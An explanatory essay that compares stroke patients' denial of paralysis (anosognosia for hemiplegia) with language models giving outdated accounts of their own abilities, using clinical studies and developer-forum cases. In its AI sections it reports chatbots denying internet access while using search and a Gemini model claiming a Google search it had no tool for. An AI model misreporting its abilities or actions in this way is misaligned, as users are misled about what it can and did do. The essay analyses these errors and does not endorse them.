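# Outdated self-models: body representation after brain injury and what language models say about their own abilities

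## What it means for a self-model to be out of date

A self-model is the information a system uses to represent what it is and what it can do. People rely on one when they judge whether they can lift a box or reach a shelf. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also hold such information, which shows in their answers when users ask about their abilities. A self-model that was once right can become wrong because the system has changed and the information has not. For more than a century, neurologists have studied a human example in patients who are paralysed by a stroke but maintain that they can move. Users of language models encounter a comparable but much less serious error.

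*Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* (Holé, Reilly and colleagues, 2020) describes a man in a rehabilitation hospital near Lyon whose left side was paralysed after a stroke in the right half of his brain. He had no complaints and could not understand why nobody helped him get up to walk. When the doctor asked where his left hand was, he held out his right. When asked whether he could move the left hand, he grabbed it with his right and shook it vigorously.

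The chatbot is ChatGPT. In January 2025 one of its users posted on the developer forum of its maker, OpenAI, in a thread called *ChatGPT internet access issues*. The user had disliked an answer and asked for another search, and ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet. When the user protested, it ran several searches in a row. This is one annoyed customer's account, and another participant guessed that OpenAI was limiting the number of searches, in which case the denial might briefly have been true.

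That excuse is harder to make for a case in the Google developer forum thread *Search grounding worked but llm didn't think it did*. A user had switched on "grounding", Google's term for basing answers on search results, and asked about the weather. The model replied that it had no internet access, then gave an answer based on a search. A second user pointed out that search results can be hours old, so the model could fairly have denied having *real-time* information, but it was wrong to deny having internet access.

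A stale self-model is one that was accurate for an earlier state of the system, or for an earlier system, and has not been revised since the change. This definition assumes that self-models are normally revised, which is an old idea in the case of the human body. *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body* (Vallar, 2024) quotes the British neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes, who wrote in 1911 of "a postural model of ourselves which constantly changes". They thought the brain records every new posture on this model and measures the next change against it. They also thought the model could include equipment, so that a woman might sense the position of the feather in her hat.

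A self-model is also more than what its owner says about itself, so those statements are evidence about the self-model, but sometimes poor evidence. A patient who denies his paralysis may behave as if he knew of it, and the Google model wrote that it had no search tool while using one.

### Anosognosia for hemiplegia

The man near Lyon had anosognosia for hemiplegia (AHP), which is unawareness of paralysis on one side of the body. The word "anosognosia" comes from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge", and means unawareness of one's own illness or disability. The neurologist Joseph Babinski proposed it at the Neurological Society of Paris on 11 June 1914, to describe two women who seemed unaware that their left sides were paralysed. According to Viader's *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*, he asked whether the unawareness was real or feigned and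 did not firmly decide. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, read him as concluding in the end that it was genuine. They also note that he left out patients with marked mental decline, which matters because a confused patient may be wrong about almost anything. Babinski singled out the condition and named it, but he was not the first to see it. Viader mentions that in 1896 Gabriel Anton, in Graz, had described hemiplegic patients who did not know they were paralysed, and several colleagues in the room in 1914 had seen similar cases.

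Patients with AHP typically say that they can raise the paralysed arm, stand, walk or climb stairs, and many still say so after trying and failing. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019) describes 29 such patients, whom neurologists at a Bronx hospital examined, typically about a day after the stroke. They asked each patient to grab the examiner's hand with the left hand, then asked, "Did you do it?" Nine patients claimed they had. Thirteen admitted that nothing had happened, although all 29 had denied their weakness when first asked about it. The other seven stayed silent or gave irrelevant answers. When 24 of the patients tried to lift both arms, 12 claimed that the left had gone up.

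Nine of the 29 patients responded with the right side of the body when the question or request concerned the left. Seven did something that suggested they knew about the paralysis, such as picking up the limp left hand with the right and carrying it towards the examiner. The man near Lyon did something similar when he shook his left hand with his right. Answers also changed from day to day. Of ten patients who had claimed to have made a movement and repeated the task later, six gave a different answer. These patients are therefore not simply reporting whatever they have stored about their bodies.

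AHP occurs mainly after damage to the right half of the brain, which controls the left side of the body. Babinski wondered whether it occurred only after right-hemisphere damage. It can also follow left-hemisphere damage, but it is harder to test for in those patients because they often have language problems and the usual test is an interview. Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, review a study that gave 42 patients with left-hemisphere damage both an interview and a test with drawings. The researchers had to exclude 22 patients from the interview and found anosognosia in 10% of the rest. They excluded only 12 from the test with drawings and found anosognosia in 40% of the rest.

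Some of the best evidence on the two hemispheres comes from the Wada test, in which doctors briefly put one hemisphere to sleep with an injection before brain surgery. In one study, all eight patients could recall the resulting weakness after the left hemisphere had been put to sleep, but none could after the right. Later studies found a smaller gap, and one found none. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, concludes that the link between AHP and the right hemisphere is real. He adds that the link is not just a by-product of neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space (usually the left) that often accompanies AHP, because patients still deny the weakness when the examiner shows them the weak limb on their good side.

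Simioni and colleagues cite estimates that AHP affects 13% to 58% of patients with right-hemisphere damage. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, give a range of 15% to 54.1%. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, give roughly 20% to 30%.

Much of the variation in reported rates comes from where investigators set the cutoff. The standard bedside scale, which Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986, runs from 0 to 3. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis unprompted, 1 if they mention it when the examiner asks about the strength of their limbs, 2 if they admit it only after the examiner demonstrates it, and 3 if they don't admit it even then. But a patient may score 1 simply because something else, such as pain, seemed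 more worth mentioning. Studies that do not count a score of 1 as anosognosia report rates of 10% to about 32%.

Timing accounts for more of the spread, because AHP usually fades. In the Bronx study, 22 patients were examined again within a week, and 15 of them (68%) then acknowledged the paralysis. Four of those 15 still claimed that the arm had moved when they tried to move it. Beccherle and colleagues say AHP usually lasts a few weeks, and *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Formica, De Salvo and colleagues, 2022) cites work that puts its usual course within three months. An investigator who examines patients in the third week will therefore count fewer cases than one who examines them on the first day.

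One hypothesis is that anosognosia for hemiplegia (AHP) involves an outdated self-model. On this view, patients answer from a stored representation of their body as it was before the stroke and fail to use a current one. Other theories explain AHP through motor commands, lost sensation or a motivated refusal to know.

### How developers make and deploy a language model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine which word or word fragment the program produces next. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they feed the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using sample conversations and ratings of the model's answers, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. The training cutoff is the date after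 which no text entered the training data.

A language model's weights stay fixed between training runs, so a user's corrections in conversation don't change them. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes an example of an outdated answer. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Wired asked about it using a version of ChatGPT with a training cutoff of September 2024, and ChatGPT answered that the capture had not happened. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question and got the correct answer. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. The answer changed because ChatGPT searched the web the second time.

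The deployer supplies the other ingredients at the time of use. The system prompt is a set of instructions that precedes the conversation, often with the date and the available tools. The tool list contains machine-readable descriptions of the functions the model can call in that session. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains the procedure with a question about today's weather in Vienna. Without tools, a model can only make up an answer or admit that it does not know. If it has a weather function, it produces a short structured request naming the function and the place. The application runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses it to write its answer.

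The same weights can therefore have different abilities in different places. A developer who wants Anthropic's model Claude to search the web through the company's basic programming interface must add a search tool to the request. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, a configuration file can allow or forbid particular tools for each helper agent, according to its documentation. In the chatbot le Chat, web search is on by default and the user can turn it off with a button, according to Mistral's *Browse the web with le Chat*. Whether a model can search the web thus depends on the session, so no answer fixed in the weights during training can be correct for every session.

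### Which way the error points

A system overclaims when its self-model lists an ability the system doesn't have, and underclaims when its self-model omits an ability the system has. If the self-model was accurate when it formed, every error corresponds to a later change, so the system overclaims abilities it has since lost and underclaims abilities it has since gained.

A self-model can become out of date when a person loses an ability. Before a stroke, a man can lift both arms and walk. Afterwards he can still lift his right arm, but he can't lift his left arm or walk. If he describes his abilities as they were before the stroke, he will wrongly say that he can lift his left arm and walk.

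Software loses abilities too. In October 2025 a user of Cursor, a programming tool, reported in *Cursor Agent CLI No Longer Has Access to Web Search* that the command-line version had lost its search function that day. An agent that described itself from the previous day's list of tools would still have offered to search. But when the user asked this one to diagnose itself, it reported that the tool was not available. So the rule gives the direction of the error when an agent relies on an outdated list, which it does not always do.

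ChatGPT in the autumn of 2023 is an example of a system gaining an ability. Its original training data ended in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had connected it to the live internet "once again", initially for some paying customers. Suppose the old list of its abilities contains answering questions and writing text, and the new list adds browsing. A model that answers from the old list then underclaims its abilities by leaving out browsing. "Once again" means that ChatGPT had been able to browse before and had lost the ability, so the sentence "I cannot browse the internet" became false, then true, then false again, regardless of what the weights contained.

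A self-model can also come from descriptions of a better-equipped system. In the thread *How to enable/disable URL context and google search grounding*, a developer gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool for telling the time but no search tool, then asked about the day's weather. The model's answer mentioned having searched Google. Another participant replied that search was not on by default in that interface. Here A contains telling the time. If S came from descriptions of assistants that do have search, it contains both telling the time and searching Google, and the model overclaims search.

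Strictly speaking, such a self-model is not out of date, because it was never true of this system, but the calculation is the same. Nothing in the thread establishes that borrowing was the cause. It is reasonable to suspect it, though, because *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found across nine evaluations that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general.

The rule is mainly useful for ruling out staleness, which cannot explain why a system claims an ability that neither it nor any predecessor ever had. An error in the expected direction is weaker evidence of staleness, since it may have other causes. In September 2025 a user of Groq, a company that hosts language models, complained in *New Compound Model (2025-Sep) thinks it cannot do web search* that a new system searched the web and then said it could not. The system looked like it was clearly underclaiming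 a gained ability, but a reply in the thread suggested that the search had worked, a visit to a particular site had failed, and the system had reported that failure.

To tell such explanations apart, we have to ask the same three questions about a patient and a language model: what is stored, what evidence about the present comes in, and what, if anything, revises what is stored.

For the patient, the stored self-model would come from a lifetime of having two working arms. The evidence that could correct it is often badly damaged. In the Bronx study, 93% of patients had lost some sensation, and *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Caronna, 2011) notes that Babinski blamed lost sensation for the whole condition. Yet most patients acknowledge the paralysis within weeks, so something does revise the model.

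The language model's stored self-model is in its weights, and its evidence is the text in the session, including a tool list that may be accurate. The two cases differ most in how the self-model is revised. A user's correction can change the rest of that conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights, unless whoever deploys the model has added the correction to the prompt.

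## The theory that patients answer from a stored picture of the healthy body

A healthy woman who is asked whether she is paralysed says no without wiggling her toes to check, because she has never been paralysed. The philosopher Glenn Carruthers thinks that patients with AHP answer the same way. He based the idea on a distinction he drew in *Types of body representation and the sense of embodiment* (2008), a paper mostly about why people feel that their bodies are their own.

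Carruthers distinguishes two kinds of body representation. The current, or "online", representation shows the body as it is now. The brain constructs it from moment to moment, and it depends directly on perception. The stored, or "offline", representation shows what the body is usually like. It is fairly stable, and the brain builds it from current representations.

People use the stored representation to answer ordinary questions about what they can do, without checking. This usually works well, since bodies seldom change much from one day to the next. A patient with AHP answers in the same way, but his stored representation was accurate only until the stroke, so he says that he can move his arm.

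The patient is unusual in that he keeps giving this answer. Carruthers asks why patients' knowledge that they are paralysed does not revise the stored representation. He thinks it is slightly off target to ask why they can't access that knowledge, because hardly anybody would look for it in order to answer. By the end of the day, a man who breaks his wrist will have stopped telling people that it works, but in AHP something prevents that revision.

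This framing assumes that the patient has accurate current information about the paralysed side. If the stroke has destroyed that information, there is nothing to update the stored representation with, and lost sensation alone might explain the denial. So it matters a good deal whether the patients know, in some sense, that they are paralysed.

### Do the patients know?

Carruthers describes how patients respond when an examiner asks them to lift a tray of glasses. Patients with AHP typically grip it at one side, as if the left hand were about to take the other. Patients who know they are paralysed grip it in the middle. This is good evidence that the patients with AHP are sincere, since someone who was hiding a paralysis they knew about would presumably not risk dropping the glasses. It also suggests that the stored representation guides patients' plans as well as their answers.

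The tray evidence has problems. Patients with AHP often have neglect too, which can shift where they judge the middle of an object to be. *Types of Body Representation* (Longo, 2016) describes a patient with neglect who marked the middle of nearby lines too far to the right. A patient like that might grip a tray to the right of centre without expecting help from the left hand, although a grip at the edge would be harder to explain this way. Patients also don't always act on their denials. Langer and Bogousslavsky mention some who deny the paralysis but avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018) quotes an older observation that patients who deny their paralysis do not usually object to staying in bed.

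Carruthers's main evidence that patients have the knowledge is that they sometimes admit it. Some do so after an examiner repeatedly confronts them with their failure at two-handed tasks. Others do so after a doctor squirts cold water into one ear. The insight lasts about 20 minutes, and then the denial returns. After a full recovery, some patients say that they knew all along. Carruthers suspects that they both knew and did not know, because the knowledge was somewhere in the brain but they did not use it in most circumstances.

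The cold water may have given the patient information that he did not have a minute earlier, in which case his admission is weak evidence of what he knew before. Bottini, Gandola and colleagues (2013), in *Caloric vestibular stimulation*, explain that the water changes the temperature in the ear canal and sets up convection currents, which stimulate the balance organs of the inner ear. Signals from these organs reach brain regions that also represent the body and the space around it. The technique can temporarily relieve neglect as well as AHP, and it can bring back lost sensation. Confrontation raises a similar doubt about what the patient already knew, because a string of failures also gives him new evidence.

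The improvement can also last longer than 20 minutes. Simioni and colleagues describe G.B., an ambidextrous patient whose right side was paralysed after damage to the left hemisphere. Putting cold or warm water in G.B.'s ear improved the score on Bisiach's four-point scale from the worst to the best, and the effect lasted two days. Carruthers can explain a relapse after 20 minutes by supposing that the correction never reached the stored representation, which is meant to be stable. Two days of correct answers are harder to explain this way.

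A case that Bottini and her colleagues reported in 2018 fits the theory better. Researchers passed a weak electrical current through a patient's scalp over the right premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements. During the stimulation, the patient became aware of his paralysis when he tried to carry out an action with his eyes open, but he still claimed he could do actions he had not attempted. This is roughly what we should expect if up-to-date information can correct a judgement about one attempt without changing the stored representation. The case involves only one patient, though, and he remained unaware of his paralysis when he tried to move with his eyes closed.

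There is also some evidence that patients have knowledge they never express. *Implicit Selective Attention* (2023) summarises an experiment by Nardone and colleagues in which patients with AHP had to respond to a target while distracting words appeared. They were slower than healthy people when the words related to paralysis, but not when the words were neutral. This may mean that they knew about the paralysis. But a patient who has spent days hearing doctors talk about paralysis, as healthy volunteers have not, might react to the word whatever he believes about his arm.

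### Phantom limbs

Carruthers finds support for his distinction in people who have lost a limb. Most people who have a limb amputated still feel that it is there, sometimes so vividly that they try to walk on a missing leg. Longo's explanation is that the body has changed but the brain's image of it has not. On Carruthers's account, perception no longer supplies a current representation of the limb, but the stored representation of the body still includes it.

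Phantom limbs also show that a stored representation can change. Over months or years, the middle of a phantom arm often fades until the fingers seem to sit on the stump. People who have phantom sensations after a spinal cord injury have also lost sensation from the limb, but they can still see it, and their phantoms do not shrink in this way. Longo infers that the shrinking comes from a conflict between what amputees feel and what they see. So vision seems to revise the stored representation, although slowly and with odd results.

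One weakness of the comparison is that amputees know the limb is gone. Their felt body is out of date but their belief is not, whereas a patient with AHP has an out-of-date belief. Phantom limbs therefore support the claim that people have a stored body representation that can persist after the body changes, but they also show that having one is not enough to make a person deny the change. Amputees can evidently correct their beliefs without correcting how the body feels, and Carruthers would need to explain why patients with AHP can't.

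Some people have phantoms of limbs they were born without, and these cannot be memories of a former limb. One proposal is that the person is feeling small finger rudiments on a stump, but *Phantomology* points out that this could explain only a subset of cases. Congenital phantoms challenge the claim that the brain builds stored representations entirely out of current ones, since the person never perceived the missing arm.

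Carruthers gave up the simple version of that claim in the year he published it. The psychologists Tsakiris and Fotopoulou (2008), in *Is my body the sum of online and offline body-representations?*, objected that the relationship could not be one-way, with current representations feeding stored ones. Carruthers agreed and added reasons of his own, but he maintained that the stored representation underlies the feeling that one's body is one's own. His concession still matters for AHP, because the most obvious explanation of why the stored representation does not change was that the building process has broken down. If there is no simple building process, that explanation needs more work.

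### Other theories of how the brain represents the body

Neurologists have also long divided body representations into a body schema and a body image, but Vallar shows that they used the two terms interchangeably for much of the twentieth century. Longo uses "body image" for the conscious experience of the body's size and shape, and "body schema" for an unconscious representation of posture that guides action. In one experiment he describes, people reached for an object that suddenly moved, and their hands changed course more than 300 milliseconds before they were aware that it had moved.

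Carruthers distinguishes representations of the body as it is now from representations of the body as it usually is. A conscious image could in principle be either kind, but Carruthers (2009), in *Is the body schema sufficient for the sense of embodiment?*, classes stored representations as part of the body image. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in 1980 the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy separated short-term body representations, which are constantly updated, from stable ones that may be partly innate. This is probably the closest precursor to Carruthers's distinction.

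There is good experimental evidence that healthy people use a stored representation. Nerve signals from the joints, skin and muscles carry information about how far each joint is bent, but not about how long the bones are. To work out where a fingertip is, the brain must combine these signals with stored information about the size of the hand. Longo and Patrick Haggard measured this stored information by having people place one hand under a board and point with a stick to where they felt each knuckle and fingertip to be. The resulting maps were badly distorted, with the hand too wide and the fingers too short. The shortening increased from the thumb to the little finger. Yet the same people were quite accurate at picking out the picture that looked most like their own hand.

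So a healthy brain can keep a wrong representation of the hand alongside a fairly accurate one, and a lifetime of looking at the hand does not correct the wrong one. This "body model" isn't outdated, since nobody's hand was ever that shape, but its persistence makes AHP seem less strange.

In an experiment with the Wada test, which anaesthetises one hemisphere of the brain, some patients made an error that really was out of date. Carruthers describes the experiment in *Somatoparaphrenia*, a blog post named after the delusion that one's own limb belongs to someone else. As many as 82% of the patients claimed that their newly paralysed arm belonged to the experimenter. About half of those patients could still point to the arm correctly. The rest pointed to where they had been holding it in the air before the anaesthetic took effect. People don't usually hold an arm in the air, so these patients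 were not drawing on a representation of what the body is usually like. They seem to have had a representation of the body's current state that had stopped updating, which does not obviously fit either of Carruthers's two categories.

People also know a great deal about their own bodies from general knowledge about bodies, which complicates the theory. Longo's example is that people know they have a pancreas, though nobody perceives it. A patient who says that he can move his arm might be relying on the general fact that arms move. His mistake would then be closer to borrowing, the suspected cause of the Gemini model's claim to have searched Google, than to staleness.

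The idea of a failed update is also popular among researchers who do not use Carruthers's terms. Jerath and Malani (2025), in *The fading self in space-disruption of default spatial representation across neurological disorders*, describe anosognosia as a failure to update the brain's predictive model, which then keeps old, inaccurate information. They blame damage to regions that combine signals from inside and outside the body. But they also attribute autism, schizophrenia and depersonalisation to disruption of the same representation, and such a broad explanation does little to explain why one patient denies his paralysis and another does not.

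### What the theory leaves unexplained

Carruthers identifies what patients answer from but does not explain what stops them from revising it. He acknowledges that an answer would be a huge part of the work. Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) later studied belief updating in these patients directly in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*.

The gap is serious because every stroke patient has a stored representation of a healthy body. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) estimates that 10–18% of acute stroke patients with weakness on one side have anosognosia, so more than four in five revise their view of themselves almost at once. The stored representation can explain why a patient's first answer might be wrong, but only a difference between patients can explain why some keep giving the wrong answer when most don't.

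The theory also does not easily explain patients who deny one deficit and admit another. AHP may affect only the arm or only the leg. A patient may admit that he has lost feeling on one side but deny that he is paralysed there. He could feel and move that side before the stroke, so the stored representation should be wrong about both abilities. If a single faulty mechanism blocked all revision, he would deny both deficits.

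Carruthers could reply that the stored representation has many parts, each corrected through its own route, and that a stroke can damage one route and spare the others. Bottini and her colleagues favour something like this because they think separate brain systems monitor separate functions. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the damaged routes, rather than the stored representation, most of the explanation.

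Motives may explain some of the selectivity instead. Gainotti's 2026 editorial cites clinical reports of patients who readily acknowledge minor problems while making implausible excuses for their paralysis. It also cites Babinski's remark that some of his patients had feared paralysis for years before they apparently failed to notice it. A patient who is wrong only about what he most dreads does not seem to have a general difficulty in updating.

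### Gainotti's alternative

In *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (2023), the neurologist Guido Gainotti proposes an explanation that doesn't rely on a stored picture of the healthy body. Language depends mainly on the left hemisphere. He thinks that language has made the left hemisphere's work more conscious and deliberate, and that the right hemisphere works more automatically. If so, people would tend to be unaware of problems caused by right-hemisphere damage, including paralysis.

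He cites neglect as an example of an automatic process going wrong. In one study, patients with neglect had to either cross out or erase the lines on a page. They missed more lines on the left when crossing them out, because the lines on the right were still there to attract their attention.

Gainotti then tested his proposal against an alternative, that the right hemisphere has a special role in awareness of oneself. If it did, he reasoned, patients should be less aware of their paralysis, which concerns their own body, than of their neglect, which concerns the space around them. He found five studies that had examined both in the same patients, and the results went the other way:

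| Study | Unaware of paralysis | Unaware of neglect or visual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bisiach and colleagues, 1986 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Berti and colleagues, 1996 | 9 of 34 (26.5%) | 8 of 17 (47%) when drawing; 6 of 10 (60%) when reading |
| Marcel and colleagues, 2004 | 12 of 42 (29%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |

Jehkonen and colleagues studied 57 patients. Ten were unaware of their neglect but aware of their weakness, and only two showed the reverse. In the remaining study, by Ronchi and colleagues, all 17 patients with neglect were unaware of it to some degree, while the patients as a group knew about their motor problems.

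These groups are small, and Gainotti acknowledges that his survey was not systematic, but the direction is consistent. However, Carruthers could accept all of these figures. Patients with a paralysed arm get evidence of the paralysis many times a day, when they try to stand up or hold a cup. Neglect consists in not noticing things, so patients get much less evidence of it. If unawareness comes from a stored self-model that current evidence fails to revise, it should be more common where there is less evidence.

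Gainotti's proposal also shares a weakness with Carruthers's. The right hemisphere presumably worked automatically before the stroke and still does afterwards, in every patient. Something true of every patient can't explain why most patients with right-hemisphere damage know that they are paralysed, or why most of the others find out within weeks. The left-hemisphere cases are also a problem for his proposal, although G.B. is a poor counterexample, because the researchers suspected that G.B.'s right hemisphere handled some language.

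The two proposals might be combined. If the right hemisphere handles information about the left side of the body with little awareness, a stroke there could leave too weak a signal to revise the stored representation. That would partly answer Carruthers's question. Gainotti's 2026 editorial adds a pilot study in which dementia patients were less aware of their trouble recognising faces when the disease mainly affected the right side of the brain. But it concludes by favouring a motivational explanation instead, in which damage to a right-sided system for regulating emotion leaves patients unable to tolerate the truth about their paralysis.

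### Patients who claim that they have just moved

Bottini and her colleagues suggest that denial has different causes in different patients. Some admit the paralysis after trying and failing to clap. Their initial denial may rest on the general knowledge that limbs move and on the memory of moving them before the stroke. This is very close to what Carruthers describes, and his theory is probably strongest for these patients.

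Other patients insist that they did clap. The theory explains this much less well, because a representation of what an arm is usually like contains no information about whether it moved ten seconds ago. Carruthers could say that the patient reasons that he can clap and tried to clap, so he must have clapped. But some of the Bronx patients claimed to have grabbed the examiner's hand, and it would be strange to infer that while looking at a hand that had done nothing. Bottini and her colleagues think that these patients have lost the ability to compare the movement they intended with the movement they made. On that view, the error arises in the brain's control of movement, where a prediction of what the arm will do may replace information about what it did.

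## Motor plans and predictions that still include the paralysed arm

When a healthy woman reaches for a cup, signals from her arm reach her brain late, so the brain also predicts the movement from the command it has just sent. This motor prediction depends on a model of how the arm responds to commands, which the brain learned while the arm worked. If a stroke paralyses the arm and the model stays the same, the brain will go on predicting movements that the arm cannot make. The patient would then have a second outdated self-model, in addition to the stored picture of the body that Carruthers describes.

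### How the brain checks a movement

*Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) describes the comparator model. When the woman wants to hold the cup, her brain works out which muscle commands should achieve this and sends them to the arm. It also uses a copy of the commands to predict where the arm will go and what she will feel. As she moves, a mechanism called the comparator checks signals from her skin, joints and eyes against the prediction. Her brain corrects small mismatches without her noticing, but a large one makes her aware that something has gone wrong.

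On this model, people's sense of having moved comes mostly from the prediction. In an experiment by Benjamin Libet, people became aware of starting a movement about 80 milliseconds before it began. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* describes another experiment, in which Haggard and Magno applied a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls the right hand. The pulse delayed the hand's movement but had little effect on when people thought it had moved.

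Healthy people can also be wrong about what their hands have done. Fourneret and Jeannerod asked people to draw a straight line on a computer screen without seeing their hand, and distorted the display so that only a crooked movement would produce a straight line. People made the crooked movement without realising it. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, later research found that people notice such errors only when they exceed about 15 degrees. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, regard AHP as an exaggerated form of this ordinary unawareness, in which the patient misses the difference between a whole movement and no movement.

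The brain normally revises its predictions when the body changes. Many people who lose an arm feel at first that they can move the phantom arm, but they often lose this ability with time. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that the phantom seems to move because the brain still sends commands to the missing arm and predicts the movement. Since no movement follows, the prediction is repeatedly wrong, and the brain gradually stops predicting movement. If the arm was paralysed before the amputation, the phantom is usually paralysed too, presumably because the brain had already revised its prediction.

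A mirror can reverse the change. An amputee moves the intact hand while watching its reflection, which appears to be the missing hand. Most amputees who do this soon feel that they can move the phantom again. Blakemore and colleagues think the false visual feedback updates the prediction.

The motor system updates itself using mismatches between predicted and actual feedback, so any theory that explains AHP through motor prediction has to account for why these mismatches do not have their usual effect.

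### Where the check might fail

The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed in 1991 that patients with AHP do not form an intention to move the paralysed arm. Without an intention, the brain issues no motor command and makes no prediction of movement. The arm stays still, so the comparator detects no mismatch and the patient never discovers the paralysis. Researchers call this the feed-forward hypothesis.

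Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert (2000), in *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action*, proposed instead that patients do intend to move, and that their brains issue commands and predict the results as usual. On this account, patients' sense of moving comes from the commands, and they don't notice the mismatch between predicted and actual results that should correct it. Frith and colleagues speculated that too little information about the arm gets through, because the stroke has damaged the relevant brain areas or because the patient neglects that side.

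Anna Berti and her colleagues agree that the intention and the prediction survive, but they blame damage to the comparator itself, which checks predictions against sensory feedback. *Action Generation, Intention, and Agency in Motor and Body Awareness Deficits* (Berti, Garbarini and Pia, 2015) argues that normal intentions can lead to false beliefs of movement when the brain cannot make this check.

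| Account | Does the patient intend to move the arm? | Why does the patient not notice the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Heilman | No | The brain predicted no movement |
| Frith and colleagues | Yes | Too little feedback from the arm gets through |
| Berti and colleagues | Yes | The comparator does not work |

Only the accounts of Frith and Berti imply that the motor system is out of date. On Heilman's account, the patient's brain doesn't plan movements the arm can't make, so the motor system is arguably better adapted to the paralysis than the patient's beliefs are. Heilman therefore needs something else, such as Carruthers's stored representation, to explain why the patient says the arm works. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou also point out that some patients insist they have just moved, and on Heilman's account it is hard to see where that sense of moving would come from without an intention.

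The accounts of Frith and Berti may also explain why the prediction stays out of date. If the brain learns from mismatches that an arm no longer responds, a patient whose brain registers no mismatch would miss the failure and never revise the prediction. This is an inference from amputees, though, and the experiments described below did not follow patients' predictions over time.

### Do patients try to move the arm?

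Heilman and his colleagues tested for intention by recording electrical activity in the chest muscles. Both sides of the brain control these muscles, so the muscles on both sides normally contract when a person uses either arm. In 1994 the researchers asked one patient with AHP to squeeze a measuring device. Both chest muscles contracted when he used his good hand, but neither did when he was supposed to use the weak one. In comparison participants, both contracted whichever hand they used. The patient's result is what the feed-forward hypothesis predicts. But Berti and her colleagues questioned whether he really had AHP, because the clinical description indicated that he could squeeze the device with his weak hand.

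Two later studies found signs of an intention to move. Hildebrandt and Zieger recorded muscle and skin responses from the paralysed arm of a 59-year-old woman with AHP when they asked her to use it or to imagine using it. Berti's group recorded from muscles at the back of the neck, which normally tighten on the side of the reaching arm. These muscles tightened in one patient with AHP, one patient who knew about the paralysis and one healthy person when each was asked to reach with the left arm.

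Each of these studies had only one patient with AHP, so they can refute the claim that no such patient intends to move but cannot show how common the intention is. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, the study of 29 patients in the Bronx, gives some idea of that. Its investigators checked whether patients leaned forward when asked to grab the examiner's hand, as people with a weak arm do when they reach. Ten patients (34%) leaned forward. The investigators acknowledge that this may be an underestimate, because a muscle can tighten without visibly moving the trunk. Heilman's account might still be right about some of the other patients.

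### Drawing circles with a paralysed hand

The best evidence that the motor system still plans for the paralysed arm comes from a drawing task. When a healthy person draws a line with one hand and a circle with the other, the line tends to become oval because the plan for the circle interferes with the plan for the line. In *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012) used this effect, called bimanual coupling, to test whether patients with AHP plan movements for their paralysed hand.

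The researchers tested three patients with AHP, five patients who were equally paralysed in the left arm but knew it, and ten healthy people. Everyone wore a blindfold. In some trials they drew vertical lines with the right hand alone, and in others they were also asked to draw circles with the left. Each trial lasted 12 seconds. A tablet recorded the path of the right hand, and the researchers measured how far it strayed from a vertical line.

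The healthy people's lines became more oval when they drew circles with the other hand. The lines of the three patients with AHP also became more oval, although their left hands were not moving. The increase was statistically significant in each of the three (p = 0.004 for the group) and similar in size to that of the healthy people. The patients who knew they were paralysed showed no such effect (p = 0.9). After each trial, participants rated how well their left hand had done, from 0 for no movement to 4 for very good. The three patients with AHP gave 3, 4 and 4, and the aware patients all gave 0.

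In another condition, participants only imagined drawing circles with the left hand while they drew lines with the right. This did not make the lines significantly more oval in any group, so the patients with AHP were doing more than picturing a circle. Lines also stayed straight in two patients with motor neglect, who can move the left hand but tend not to use it. The effect apparently depended on whether the person planned a movement, even if the hand could not make it.

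Piedimonte (2015) found a similar effect in one patient with AHP who tried to grasp objects of different sizes. How wide the patient opened the healthy hand varied with what the paralysed hand was meant to be doing. Patients who knew they were paralysed did not show the effect.

The drawing study is small, but its result is hard to explain as politeness or confusion, because a patient would need to know about the coupling effect to fake it. The result also suggests that an old motor plan can last for weeks. The patients with AHP were tested 28, 32 and 62 days after their strokes, although the arm had given them no reason to keep planning movements for it.

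The aware patients had been paralysed for about as long (25 to 60 days) but showed no effect. Garbarini and colleagues suggest that these patients' motor systems had learned about the paralysis. They cite a study by Franz and Ramachandran, who found coupling in amputees who vividly felt their phantom hands move, but not in amputees whose arms had been paralysed long before the amputation. Alternatively, the aware patients may not have tried to draw the circle because they knew they couldn't.

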